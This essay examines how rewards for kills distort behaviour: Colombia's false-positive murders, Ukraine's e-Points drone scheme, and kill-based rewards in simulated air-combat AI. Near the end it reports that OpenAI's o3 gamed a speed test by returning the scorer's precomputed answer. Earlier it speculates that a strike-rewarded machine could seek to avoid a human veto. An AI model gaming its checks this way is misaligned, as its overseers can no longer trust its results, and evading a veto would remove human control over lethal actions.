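Acemoglu and colleagues build on a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In that model a worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer who pays strongly for whatever it can measure distorts the way the worker divides it. In the Colombian version, the worker is an army officer with two tasks. Good effort goes into fighting guerrillas and produces true positives, meaning real guerrillas killed. Bad effort goes into killing civilians and disguising them. The army rewards the officer for what appears in the reports:

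rewarded output = true kills + α × false kills

The number α, between 0 and 1, represents how weak the local courts are. At 0, the courts expose every false kill, so the officer gets no credit for any. At 1, the officer gets as much credit for murdering a civilian as for killing a guerrilla.

Let *p* be the value to the officer of one unit of rewarded output. It rises with the strength of the army's incentives and with how much the officer cares about them, so it is higher for someone hoping for promotion. Good effort *g* and bad effort *b* also burden the officer. The burdens are ½*cg*² and ½*kb*², where *c* and *k* are constants, so each further unit of either effort adds more burden than the last.

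In the simplest case, no civilian dies by accident, and effort on one task does not make the other harder. The officer keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. For good effort that happens when *cg* = *p*, and for bad effort when *kb* = α*p*, so:

*g* = *p*/*c* and *b* = α*p*/*k*

Suppose *p* is 6, *c* is 3, *k* is 2 and α is ½. The officer puts in 2 units of good effort and 1.5 of bad. If the army doubles the incentive, these become 4 and 3. The same payment increases both, so the army cannot get more fighting without also getting more murder. If better courts halve α instead, bad effort falls to 0.75 and good effort stays at 2. The paper measures kills on a logarithmic scale, so the number of deaths changes by more than the effort does.

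The full model drops both simplifications. If staging murders takes time away from fighting, better courts also shift some effort back to fighting guerrillas. Allowing for accidents lets the economists test a more innocent explanation, in which the dead civilians were bystanders whom units passed off as guerrillas after real battles. Weak courts would then make real fighting more rewarding too, since the bystanders would add to the officer's score, and genuine kills should have risen most where the courts were weak. If soldiers were murdering civilians deliberately, only false kills would have had to rise there.

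### What the municipal records show

The study follows 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Its figures for killings come from data collected by CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that draws on newspapers and on reports from the clergy, who are present even in remote areas. To measure how weak the courts were before the rewards began, the economists calculated what share of all complaints against public officials in each municipality from 1995 to 1999 concerned judicial staff.

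They also recorded who commanded the army brigades in each place. The army nearly tripled during the decade, from about 160,000 soldiers to 430,000, and ran short of generals, so it gave colonels command of brigades that generals would previously have led. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, and a brigade's results could decide it. In the model's terms, a colonel had a higher *p* than a general.

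| Average per municipality and year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive cases | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| True-positive cases | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Guerrillas and other rebels killed in them | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

False-positive cases rose thirteenfold while the rewards were in force, then fell below their starting level. Genuine cases hardly changed at first, and the number of rebels killed in them fell by almost a third. A single air raid that killed 260 guerrillas in September 2002 accounts for some of that fall. Without it, the earlier average would be about 1.17 and the fall about a quarter. The guerrillas had also withdrawn to more remote areas, where they were harder to find.

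The national averages can't settle whether the rewards also increased genuine kills. Those kills drop sharply once the rewards end, as the last column shows, but soldiers began to fear prosecution at about the same time. In 2008 the press reported that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town on the edge of Bogotá. The government then amended Directive 29, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors.

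The economists therefore rely mainly on comparisons between places. Between 2003 and 2008, false-positive killings rose more in municipalities with more colonels in command, and also in those with weaker courts. The extra rise had not begun by 2002 and was gone by 2009, even though the share of brigades under colonels grew from 22 per cent during the reward years to 44 per cent afterwards. If colonels had simply been worse at controlling their men, or at hiding what they did, the difference should have lasted.

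Genuine kills rose slightly less where courts were weak, though the difference could be chance. This counts against the explanation that the civilians were bystanders killed in combat. Genuine kills rose somewhat more under colonels, so the incentives may have led to a little more real fighting.

The economists calculated that if a general had commanded every brigade, there would have been 6 to 7 per cent fewer false-positive killings and about 2 per cent fewer genuine kills. If the courts in every municipality had been as good as the best in the data, there would have been 9 to 10 per cent fewer false-positive killings and 1 or 2 per cent more genuine kills. Better courts would have prevented about 112 of the 1,181 civilian deaths in the sample.

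That is a small reduction after a thirteenfold increase. Both calculations leave the rewards in place, and the economists think that removing them might have mattered much more. Their measure of the courts is also crude, because a count of complaints misses judges whom people are too frightened to complain about, and such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it was. Even so, the estimates give little support to the idea that an army can keep strongly rewarding kills and rely on the courts to remove the harm.

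Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their estimates are not causal effects, because something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. The result for courts is more robust than the result for colonels, which shrinks by a third to a half when the economists allow each municipality its own trend and loses statistical significance when they leave out the other local characteristics. Colonels also commanded fewer than 1 per cent of brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the comparison rests mostly on the later years.

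In Brigade XI, reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60 after a change of commander. A Colonel Borja, who led a special unit under the brigade, confessed to 57 false positives. He said that the brigade's commander at the time, another colonel, wanted it to rank first among brigades by rebels killed, and that officers who missed their quota lost their posts. When General Jorge Salgado took over, he was suspicious of the very large number of reported kills, even though it made his own brigade look good. He investigated it and dismissed Borja without needing a court to intervene.

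### Why an officer gains from a weak court

So far the courts have been fixed, but in the paper's second proposition the officer can influence them. In the simple case above, the officer's profit from false killings, after subtracting the cost of effort, is α²*p*²/2*k*, or 2.25 with the same numbers as before. A reform that halved α would reduce this profit by about 1.69, to about 0.56.

If the army doubles the incentive, the officer's profit becomes 9 under the weak court and 2.25 under the better one. The same reform would now reduce that profit by 6.75, four times as much as before. The officer's interest in keeping the court weak therefore quadruples, while the effort that goes into false killings doubles.

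Under the proposition, an officer gains from a weaker court unless he strongly dislikes risk, and he gains more if promotion matters a great deal to him. When courts are weak, more of his reward depends on false kills, whose number is uncertain, so a very risk-averse officer might prefer a stricter court and a steadier income. Whether an officer acts on his preference depends on his power over judges and witnesses, and on what he risks by using it. A machine trained on a reward for strikes could have a comparable incentive to avoid a human veto.

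Complaints against judicial staff made up about 7 per cent of all complaints before, during and after the reward years, so by this measure the courts did not get worse on average. But they got worse where colonels commanded, relative to places where generals did. With every brigade under a colonel instead of a general, the share was about 1.5 percentage points higher during the reward years, a difference of roughly a fifth of the average share.

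This is the least secure of the paper's main findings. Complaints in the same municipalities had dipped unusually in 2002, just before the rewards began, which the economists call concerning. When they remove extreme observations, the dip disappears and the later rise remains. But in a version of the main test that adds a separate term for 2009, the rise is smaller and no longer statistically significant. The complaints also don't show who weakened the courts. The economists cite separate case evidence that officers sometimes worked to corrupt and obstruct the courts. According to Alston, as many as 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

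The courts in this study examined killings after they had happened, whereas someone with a veto can stop a killing beforehand. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about vetoes. It does suggest that when an army decides how much to reward killings, it should not assume that the checks on them will stay as strong however large the reward is.

The rewards did not obviously make anyone safer either. Attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries fell no faster in municipalities under colonels, and government attacks on armed groups became less frequent there.

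### What the tribunal has found since

The peace tribunal's cases have added detail about checks inside the army, which the complaints data do not cover. In September 2025 the tribunal convicted 12 former members of the La Popa battalion who had admitted their part, and sentenced them to five to eight years of restrictions and reparation work outside prison. International IDEA's *Special Jurisdiction for Peace delivers its first two rulings* (2025) records criticism that such sentences were lenient. The sentences became final on appeal in July 2026, as El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026) reported.

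Their commander, Colonel Hernán Mejía, denied responsibility and went to trial. On 19 December 2025 the tribunal sentenced him to 20 years in prison, its maximum, for 72 killings. He said he would appeal. His defence did not dispute that the crimes had happened, but argued that he had never given an illegal order. The judges found that he had controlled the operations, the "reports, numbers" and the official account that made the killings look lawful. Mejía had been one of the army's most decorated officers. The minister of defence removed him in January 2007, after a subordinate made allegations against him.

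Several witnesses against Mejía had served under him, and the tribunal offers lighter sentences to people who confess and help establish the truth. That gives former soldiers a reason to admit their own part, and perhaps also to blame their superiors. The tribunal can compare confessions with military records and families' reports. Armando Pumarejo, whose son was murdered by soldiers inside the battalion's base in 2002, told Justice Info that the confessions matched what the families already knew.

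The prosecutions have since reached retired generals. In July 2026 a retired major general accepted that the pressure and incentives he had imposed on his subordinates contributed to 28 killings, according to El País' *General (r) admite ante la JEP responsabilidad por 28 falsos positivos* (2026). On 19 November the tribunal named ten retired generals as most responsible for the spread of the killings between 2005 and 2008. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) summarises the ruling, which describes a de facto policy of treating combat kills as the main sign of success. The tribunal asked seven of the ten to acknowledge responsibility and sent the cases of the other three to its prosecutors because they had repeatedly refused to do so.

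One of those three is Mario Montoya, who led the army from 2006 to 2008. Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) reports the tribunal's finding that he institutionalized body counting and set up ways to cover up the killings, including measures that only appeared to respond to the irregularities coming to light. The ruling also covers conduct in the army's Inspection General, the office that should have been checking the other units. These findings are not yet a conviction, but they are close to what the economists' second proposition predicts, with the army's internal controls in place of the local courts.

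The cases against generals also affect how to interpret the finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that there were more killings where colonels led brigades. Acemoglu and colleagues attributed this to the colonels' hopes of promotion. Those hopes depended on what their superiors rewarded, so a general at headquarters could do a great deal to increase the killing without commanding a brigade himself.

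The ruling suggests that rewards were not the only cause. The judges attribute the earlier killings to factors including pressure for results, collusion with paramilitaries and the habit of treating certain civilians as guerrilla supporters. They have established the circumstances of 2,702 deaths between 2002 and 2008. About 625 occurred from 2002 to 2004 and 2,077 from 2005 to 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007. Directive 29 dates from late 2005, so it cannot have started the practice, but the killings became far more frequent while it was in force.

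The tribunal's count of all known victims is much larger. For years the official figure was 6,402, covering 2002 to 2008. In April 2026 the tribunal raised it to 7,837, in a revision that extended the period to 1990–2016 and drew on more sources (Dorado Suaza, 2026, *Colombia's JEP increases number of 'false positive' killings to 7,837*). On 19 November it added 124 people, raising the total to 7,961, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026).

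Uribe objected to the April figure because it included 18 years in which he was not president, as Panza (2026) reports in *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*. He is right that the new total is not a count for his presidency. For the years of the rewards, 6,402 remains the closer figure, although it starts a year too early. It is more than five times the number of deaths in the economists' sample. The comparisons between municipalities still hold if newspapers and priests missed killings at the same rate everywhere, but if they missed more where courts were weak and witnesses were afraid, the study understates how much the courts mattered.

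## Ukraine: points for verified drone strikes

Under Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, drone units send videos of their strikes to Kyiv, where reviewers check them and award e-Points, credits that the units spend on new equipment. Colombian soldiers also usually supplied the evidence for the kills they claimed, but for years few outsiders examined it. The Ukrainian scheme recorded 819,737 hits with video confirmation in 2025, almost 240,000 of them on Russian personnel, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov on results of Drone Army. Bonus* (2026).

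### From strike to purchase

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, first suggested the scheme in the summer of 2023, but the generals rejected it. Nearly a year later he took it to President Zelensky's war council, and Zelensky ordered the generals to carry it out (Shuster, 2025, *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare*, TIME). The scheme began in August 2024.

To claim points, a unit first has to film its strike. The camera on an attack drone shows the approach but cuts out on impact, so a surveillance drone may film the result. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). The unit uploads the videos to DELTA, a military system that combines reconnaissance from many sources into one picture of the battlefield.

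Reviewers then decide what the videos show. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* (2025) reports from an office block in Kyiv where a team sorts thousands of strikes a day into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different amounts. Shuster describes a board of experts and officers that verifies the strikes at the end of each month, adds up the points and publishes a ranking of the best units. Al-Majdalani reports that the points arrive within a few hours, so the review may have become faster since 2025.

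At first, units converted their points into cash to buy equipment. *Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System*, by Litnarovych and Frolova, reported that Fedorov announced on 10 July 2025 that units would soon be able to spend points directly on Brave1 Market, a government website. Units there choose from more than 1,600 products and order from the manufacturer, and the defence ministry pays. Fedorov told Shuster that delivery took about ten days on average, though some commanders have complained that their drones came too slowly.

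In the market's first year, units ordered equipment worth $1 billion, and more than 400 of them received around 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic systems, according to ministry figures cited in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026).

### The price list

*Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025), a New York Times report, has the fullest public list of prices.

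| What a unit does | Points earned, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Wounds or kills a Russian soldier | 8 or 12 |
| Wounds or kills a Russian drone pilot | 15 or 25 |
| Damages or destroys a tank | 20 or 40 |
| Destroys a multiple rocket launcher | up to 70 |
| Captures a soldier alive with a drone's help | 120 |

Barker also gives the prices of three types of drone that units can buy with points. A basic attack drone costs 1.3 points, one with a thermal camera costs 4.5, and a Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, costs 43.

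Killing a soldier originally earned two points. Russia then began to send infantry forward alone or in groups of two or three, and kept its vehicles further back, so Ukrainian officials raised the points for killing a soldier relative to those for destroying a tank. Accounts conflict on when this happened. Barker dates the rise to six points to October 2024 and the rise to twelve to May 2025. But in July 2025 the BBC quoted Brave1, the agency that runs the scheme, as saying that a kill "now" earned six. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, a government page, says the reward doubled in September 2025, and Laichter gives the same month.

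One brigade's results for May 2025 also suggest that killing a soldier still earned six points. The Birds of the Magyar hit about 6,500 targets that month, including 2,221 Russian soldiers, and exchanged their points for 600 Vampire drones, which would have required 25,800 points. At twelve points each, the soldiers alone would have earned more than that, 26,652, if all of them had died. Some were probably only wounded, so this calculation does not prove much by itself, but together with the BBC's report it makes September the better-supported date for the rise to twelve.

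The date of the earlier rise is less certain. Fedorov told Shuster in the spring of 2025 that he had raised the award from four points to six a few weeks before. Either Barker's date of October 2024 is too early, or the award rose in more steps than she lists. The scheme was running by 2024, when Shuster saw the first monthly ranking. Al-Majdalani dates its start to 2025, but that is when the online market opened.

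Officials have kept changing the list. By the autumn of 2025, units could also earn points for reconnaissance, for hits by drones with AI guidance, and for moving supplies or wounded soldiers with ground robots. In March 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence added snipers, army aviation and the mobile crews that shoot down drones, along with a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, according to its *Updated e-Points system*. In April it announced that a strike on a drone operator would earn twice as many points as one on an infantryman. Barker's list already put the operator at slightly more than double, so the announcement may have confirmed the existing value or restored one that had fallen. Outsiders can no longer check, because by May 2026 the ministry had classified the point values.

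The latest change, on 4 December 2026, gave short-range air defence units five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone as for hitting a conventional Shahed with a piston engine. This is probably the safest kind of kill to reward, because a jet drone can't surrender and a gunner is unlikely to mistake a civilian for one.

### How kills pay for more drones

The 12 points for killing a soldier buy nine basic drones. If each of a unit's drones has a one-in-five chance of killing a soldier, ten drones will kill two soldiers on average and earn 24 points, enough for 18 new drones. If another unit's drones succeed only one time in twenty, ten will earn six points on average, enough for four. The first unit nearly doubles its stock each round, while the second unit's stock shrinks and it has to depend on ordinary supply.

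A unit that spends all its points on basic drones breaks even when

chance of a kill per drone × points per kill = price of a drone

At twelve points a kill, it needs a success rate of about 11 per cent. At six points it would need 22 per cent, and at the original two points, 65 per cent. Raising the price of a soldier therefore did more than make such kills attractive. It allowed units with a much lower success rate to pay for their own drones by hunting infantry. (The drone prices come from a video that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's unmanned forces, posted in June 2025, and they may have changed. The calculation also leaves out points for wounding.)

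Yuriy Fedorenko, commander of the Achilles drone regiment, told Barker that Ukraine needs at least two attack drones for every Russian infantryman. If two basic drones were enough, a unit would spend 2.6 points on each kill and earn twelve. Units spend part of the surplus on surveillance drones and jammers, and they lose drones to weather and enemy jamming, but a successful unit can still grow quickly.

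The designers intended this, since it sends equipment to the units that use it best. But it also sends more equipment to units that happen to face many exposed Russian troops than to equally skilled units on quiet stretches of the front. Ordinary military procurement continues alongside the market, which reduces this effect.

The loop can change how an army fights even if no soldier cares about points. A drone commander in Achilles who goes by the call sign Stun told Barker that his men go where they are needed and do not chase points. Even if that were true of every commander in Ukraine, units whose habits happened to score well would still receive more drones, and over time they would fly a larger share of the missions. Training on a reward changes a machine in much the same way.

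### Kill or capture

Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one. One of the reviewers in Kyiv told the BBC that this is because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own. The ratio was already ten to one in July 2025, when a kill earned six points, so the points for a capture have probably risen with the points for a kill.

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to kill a particular soldier succeeds, and *q* the chance that an attempt to capture him does. On average the first attempt earns 12*p* points and the second 120*q*. If time and risk don't matter, trying for the capture scores better whenever

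*q* > *p*/10

If a strike would kill an enemy soldier half the time, an attempt to capture him needs to succeed only a little more than one time in twenty to earn more points on average.

Time changes the result a good deal. If a capture takes six times as long as a strike, and the crew could spend that time on other targets of the same kind, *q* has to exceed six tenths of *p*, or 30 per cent in this example. Somebody also has to bring the prisoner in, or guide him in with a drone, across a contested strip that the Post puts at 18 to 24 miles wide. But if the crew can still lawfully strike a soldier who refuses to surrender, offering him the chance first only delays the strike.

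The capture bonus has no effect where capture is impossible. For a pilot with a single-use attack drone and nobody near enough to collect a prisoner, *q* is close to zero. He earns twelve points for killing an enemy soldier and none for leaving him alone. If the soldier has surrendered, the law forbids the strike, but the pilot still earns points for it unless the reviewers refuse to award them.

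It is hard to know how often the bonus has saved a life. Zelensky said in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry and that its defenders had surrendered. He gave no place or date, so the Post could not verify the claim, and he did not mention points. Armies have tried other rewards for restraint, with mixed results.

The same calculation applies to the new point value for jet drones. A crew that can wait for a jet drone will score better by waiting if its chance of hitting one is more than a fifth of its chance of hitting a piston-engined Shahed, but a Shahed it lets past can still hit a city. Whether crews will hold their fire is a guess, since the ministry has only just announced the change.

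### What the points have changed

Fedorov told Shuster that after he raised the reward for killing a soldier from four points to six, "the kill count doubled in a month." If so, drone units respond strongly to points. But the scheme counts only the kills that units film and submit, and a higher reward gives them more reason to film and submit kills they would have made anyway. The count could therefore rise faster than the number of deaths.

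Digital State UA reports that drones "eliminated" more than 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. This longer comparison has a similar weakness, because many more units joined the points system over the same period. Lasar's Group, one of the best drone units in the country, stayed out until the end of 2024, and by July 2025 Fedorov put participation at 90 to 95 per cent of fighting units. Some of the increase must come from units that were already killing Russian soldiers but had only begun to report it through the system.

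There is better evidence that the points changed how units organise themselves. Soldiers told Barker that some infantry units without proper drone teams had created them to earn equipment. Lasar's commander, Pavlo Yelizarov, refused to join the scheme because he thought a professional army should have its own ways to assess strikes and allocate drones. He now concedes that it has made Ukraine's drone warfare more efficient. A soldier from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that his exhausted comrades found the scheme a decent motivation. Another soldier, call sign Snake, said that points would not stop people deserting.

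Officials have clearly tried to steer units towards harder or more useful targets, such as drone pilots, hidden guns and now jet drones. It is less clear how much the points have changed which targets units choose. According to defence officials, drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in April 2026. The Post attributes the toll partly to the decision to double the points for soldiers and partly to Russia's practice of sending masses of men against Ukrainian positions, which would have raised the toll whatever the points were.

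Soldiers have also described some of the waste that Goodhart's law predicts. Red, a pilot who works with Stun, said that when a Russian vehicle comes out of the forest, "there's basically a line of drones waiting to strike it." Vehicles have become so rare that crews might queue for them without any reward, but offering forty points for a tank probably makes the queue longer. Stun recalled arguments in group chats when several units had attacked the same vehicle and each claimed the hit. A soldier named Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Attacking a disabled vehicle is not always wasteful, since the enemy can tow it away and repair it.

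Red's team once lost such a race. Another team hit the armoured vehicle first, so Red's team got nothing for it and instead burned a log raft that the vehicle had been towing for river crossings. The raft earned no points either, because the list had no entry for rafts. Barker presents this as one of the scheme's kinks, and other soldiers complained to her about valuable equipment that earned nothing. But the story also counts against the darkest view of the scheme, because the crew destroyed something useful to the enemy even though it would earn them nothing.

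Ukrainian units raise much of their money from private donors, and a high ranking gives them free advertising. Some commanders have become celebrities who appear on talk shows and sell T-shirts with their unit's logo. Yelizarov worried that the Russians could also use the ranking to choose which units to hunt.

Other dangers are so far only predictions. Al-Majdalani expects pilots to accept riskier missions to climb the ranking, and units that have specialised in one kind of target to be poorly matched to new priorities when the point values change. Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), an article by two US Army lawyers who largely defend the scheme, concedes that a unit might strike on incomplete intelligence to earn points. None of the soldiers quoted by Barker, Shuster and the BBC describes an unlawful strike made for points, but a soldier who had made one would have little reason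 to tell a journalist.

### What a reviewer can see

Video makes invented kills easier to detect, because a crew has to show the strike on video. The founder of one drone unit, who showed Shuster the first ranking, called the scheme an antidote to false reporting to the high command. Time stamps help reviewers notice when two units claim the same strike. The second camera helps when an explosion blinds the first, as often happened on the gunships over Laos.

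Reviewers have more trouble telling the dead from the wounded, because a soldier lying still in grainy footage may be either. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *"Army of Drones Bonus" program delivers results* (2026), describes the soldiers in its 240,000 hits on personnel as killed or critically wounded, while other official statements call them eliminated.

This uncertainty matters because the point values could reward killing a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight and is therefore a protected person. If reviewers count only the final result, killing him raises the award from eight points to twelve. On that assumption, the expected gain would exceed the points needed to buy a second basic drone whenever that drone's chance of killing him was above about one in three. A reviewer could see what had happened and refuse the extra points if the unit submitted the whole sequence and the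 rules required him to check it.

Surrender is even harder to judge from video. The Post's report opens with footage from April 2026, in which a drone of the Spartan Brigade, an assault unit of Ukraine's National Guard, descended toward a Russian soldier in a field. He saw it at the last moment, raised his hands above his head and began to run before the picture cut out. A second video showed his body. The Post does not call this a surrender. Under the law of war, a soldier who clearly shows that he is surrendering becomes a protected person, provided that he does not try to escape, and this man both raised his hands and ran. He may have been pleading or only panicking. The videos leave little doubt that the drone hit him, but they do not settle whether he was legally protected.

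The camera often shows less than that. When Fedorov demonstrated the scheme to Shuster, he played a thermal video of a night strike in which the target looked more like a white blob than a person. The target froze, and the drone dropped its charge. Fedorov said the strike was worth six points. A reviewer could confirm the explosion and the figure beneath it, but would have to rely on the figure's location and the unit's account to conclude that it was a Russian soldier able to fight.

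A video also doesn't show how much a strike mattered to the war. A unit earns twelve points for an infantryman whether he was about to storm a trench or had got lost on the way to it.

The reviewers also see only what units send them. The Lieber Institute article notes that it is unclear from reports on the scheme whether units must submit all their footage, and that a unit with a choice might withhold footage of a questionable strike. The unit would lose some points but avoid leaving a record of the strike. The archive is therefore a better safeguard against exaggerated claims than against strikes that units want to hide.

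### Procurement reform or kill metric

The two lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue that the scheme can make soldiers more likely to obey the law of war. Crews must film their attacks, and the evidence this leaves for investigators should deter crimes. If only lawful strikes earn points, crews also have to obey the law to earn better weapons. They add that Ukraine is short of munitions, so a unit has reason not to waste drones on hasty strikes.

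Their case depends on the stated assumption that the scheme "presumably" rewards only lawful strikes. They also write that the scheme does not seem designed to let leaders question operational decisions, and that the recordings are meant more to protect soldiers from false accusations than to second-guess them. A review with that purpose may catch a faked kill and still approve an unlawful one. Their argument from scarcity is also weaker than when the article appeared in June 2025. A kill then earned six points, enough for four basic drones. It now probably earns enough for nine, so a unit that risks a drone on a doubtful target loses less if the attempt fails and gains more if the reviewers accept the kill.

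Joe Murphy, writing in International Politics in 2026, sees the scheme mainly as an innovation in procurement and logistics by a country that urgently needs equipment for a war of attrition. He accepts that it raises real moral and legal questions, but thinks critics who describe it as war turned into a video game are wrongly borrowing that picture from writing about American drone strikes after 2001. An American officer in Germany similarly told Shuster that the US Army can take years to order, receive and deploy a new weapon, while the Ukrainians had cut the time to a week.

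Murphy is probably right about why Ukraine adopted the scheme. But equipment is also the reward, and supplying units according to their kills gives them a reason to pursue whatever counts as a kill. Fedorov, by then defence minister, made much the same point in March 2026 when he said that the more targets units destroy, the more points they earn. Ukraine could have kept the fast online market and given out credits by another rule, such as the length of front a unit holds. But it would then have lost the scheme's power to motivate units and to steer them by setting the points for each target, which Fedorov values as much as the speed.

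Some critics object to the effect on the people who take part. Sir Rich Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, visited a Ukrainian drone headquarters in the summer of 2026 and watched the count of confirmed kills rise by eight in two hours. *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine ‘kill zone’* (Parker, 2026) reports that he admired the Ukrainians' resolve but felt uncomfortable about how the system dressed up killing. Gyunduz Mamedov, a former prosecutor who advises Ukraine's forces on the ethics of drone warfare, worries that such systems make the war feel less real to those who fight it. Neither says the points have led to unlawful strikes, and their objection would apply even if every strike were lawful.

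*How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine* (2026), an article for The Conversation by Loughborough University professor Sarah Mills and a co-author, raises a question about the victims. Russia has recruited men from countries such as Bangladesh, Nepal, Cuba and Kenya, some of them through deceit or coercion, and one Bangladeshi recruit said that the Russians used foreigners as human shields. Killing such a man earns a Ukrainian unit the same twelve points as killing a willing Russian volunteer. The law of war generally allows attacks on both, so the points do not by themselves make the strike unlawful. But apart from the bonus for any prisoner, they give a unit no reason to try harder to get these men to surrender, even though they might be the most willing to do so.

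Ukraine has an advantage over the armies that counted bodies in Vietnam and Colombia because its officials revise the point values often and can see within weeks how units respond. If too many crews go after tanks, the ministry can lower the points for hitting one. But it can correct only the faults it notices, and much of what it notices comes from footage that units choose to upload. Al-Majdalani argues that every change in point values is a strategic decision and deserves open debate. Since then the ministry has made the values secret, which hides Ukraine's priorities from the Russians but also prevents outsiders from judging what the scheme now rewards.

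## How a battlefield score can become a machine's objective

A score for kills can shape a drone's software even when the points go to military units, as Ukraine's e-Points do. Engineers may write such a score into the reward function when they train a system in simulation. They may also train a target recogniser on footage that soldiers filmed to earn points. Units may order the drones that earn them the most points, leading manufacturers to copy those designs. Researchers have published a good deal about training in simulation, but much less is public about the use of this footage or the effect of points on orders.

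### Rewards in simulated dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another. A program damaged its opponent by keeping it within a narrow cone ahead of its own aircraft's nose, at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet, and did more damage at closer range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the Lockheed Martin team that came second, describes the reward built into the simulator as based only on the damage dealt.

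Such a reward is hard to learn from, because an untrained program that never lines up a shot earns nothing. The team, advised by fighter pilots, therefore added rewards and penalties for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. It rewarded one program for getting behind the opponent, where the opponent could not shoot back. It instead rewarded two others, the "shooters", for pointing at the opponent from any side, and they learned to attack from every direction, including head-on.

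The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, flew straight at its opponents while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In its report on the final, the Center for Public Integrity notes that American pilots in training normally may not face off like this or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule is meant to prevent accidents, but it also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris. Heron's program shot down 213 computer opponents and lost 16 times, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The simulator's rules, as Pope and colleagues describe them, list gunfire and flying too low as ways to lose, but not debris. Heron's tactic worked well under those rules, though it might have killed a real pilot.

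The Lockheed Martin program had the opposite fault and was too cautious. In the final it landed 7 per cent more shots than Heron's, but from further away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off and prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking. The team suspects this came from its decisions to make the simulated aircraft ten times harder to destroy, so that the programs would get more practice at close range, and to give its program no information about how badly damaged the opponent was. The team writes that it "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories."

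DARPA later put similar agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew practice dogfights against human pilots in 2023. The agents had taught themselves in what the programme's manager called "billions" of simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations lacked rules against overloading the airframe, and that the programme added such rules before the live dogfights. The aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video described by Breaking Defense (2024). Trained agents can evidently follow such norms, but somebody has to notice which ones the simulator lacks.

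### Kill rewards since 2025

Several recent simulations still reward kills directly. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a study of cooperating fighter aircraft, gives the team a reward for each enemy destroyed, a penalty for each loss and a further reward for winning. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a "killing reward" but sets some penalties high enough to outweigh it. For example, a program that shoots down two opponents and then leaves the permitted area should receive a negative score.

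Pure kill scores have become less attractive for technical reasons, not out of restraint. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) mentions an earlier group that trained agents on kill results alone. It argues that rewards given only at the end of a fight make learning slow and unstable, so its own reward combines winning with good positioning and avoiding missiles.

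*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) rewards a kill more highly if the attacker comes from behind, and penalises crashing, getting shot down and every shot fired. The penalty for firing discourages waste, but it is only a hundredth of the largest kill reward, so firing can raise the expected score even when a hit is unlikely. Nothing in the reward penalises hitting the wrong aircraft, and the simulation contains only two teams of fighters, so a program trained there can learn when a shot is worth the ammunition but not that there are people it must never shoot at.

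Researchers can also leave kills out of the reward. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) reward a pair of aircraft for pointing at the enemy while the enemy points elsewhere, and for having the speed to exploit that position. In earlier informal tests, they rewarded each aircraft separately. The two then pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered, much as Ukrainian crews have queued up to hit the same vehicle. With the shared reward, Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. The pilots' opinion is the main evidence that the tactics were sound, and the simulated opponents followed fixed rules. The researchers plan to add a term for the probability of a kill.

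### Reward hacking and missing limits

Reward hacking is easiest to recognise when the goal is clear. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to make code run faster. The model wrote code that found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. The code appeared extremely fast because it skipped the calculation.

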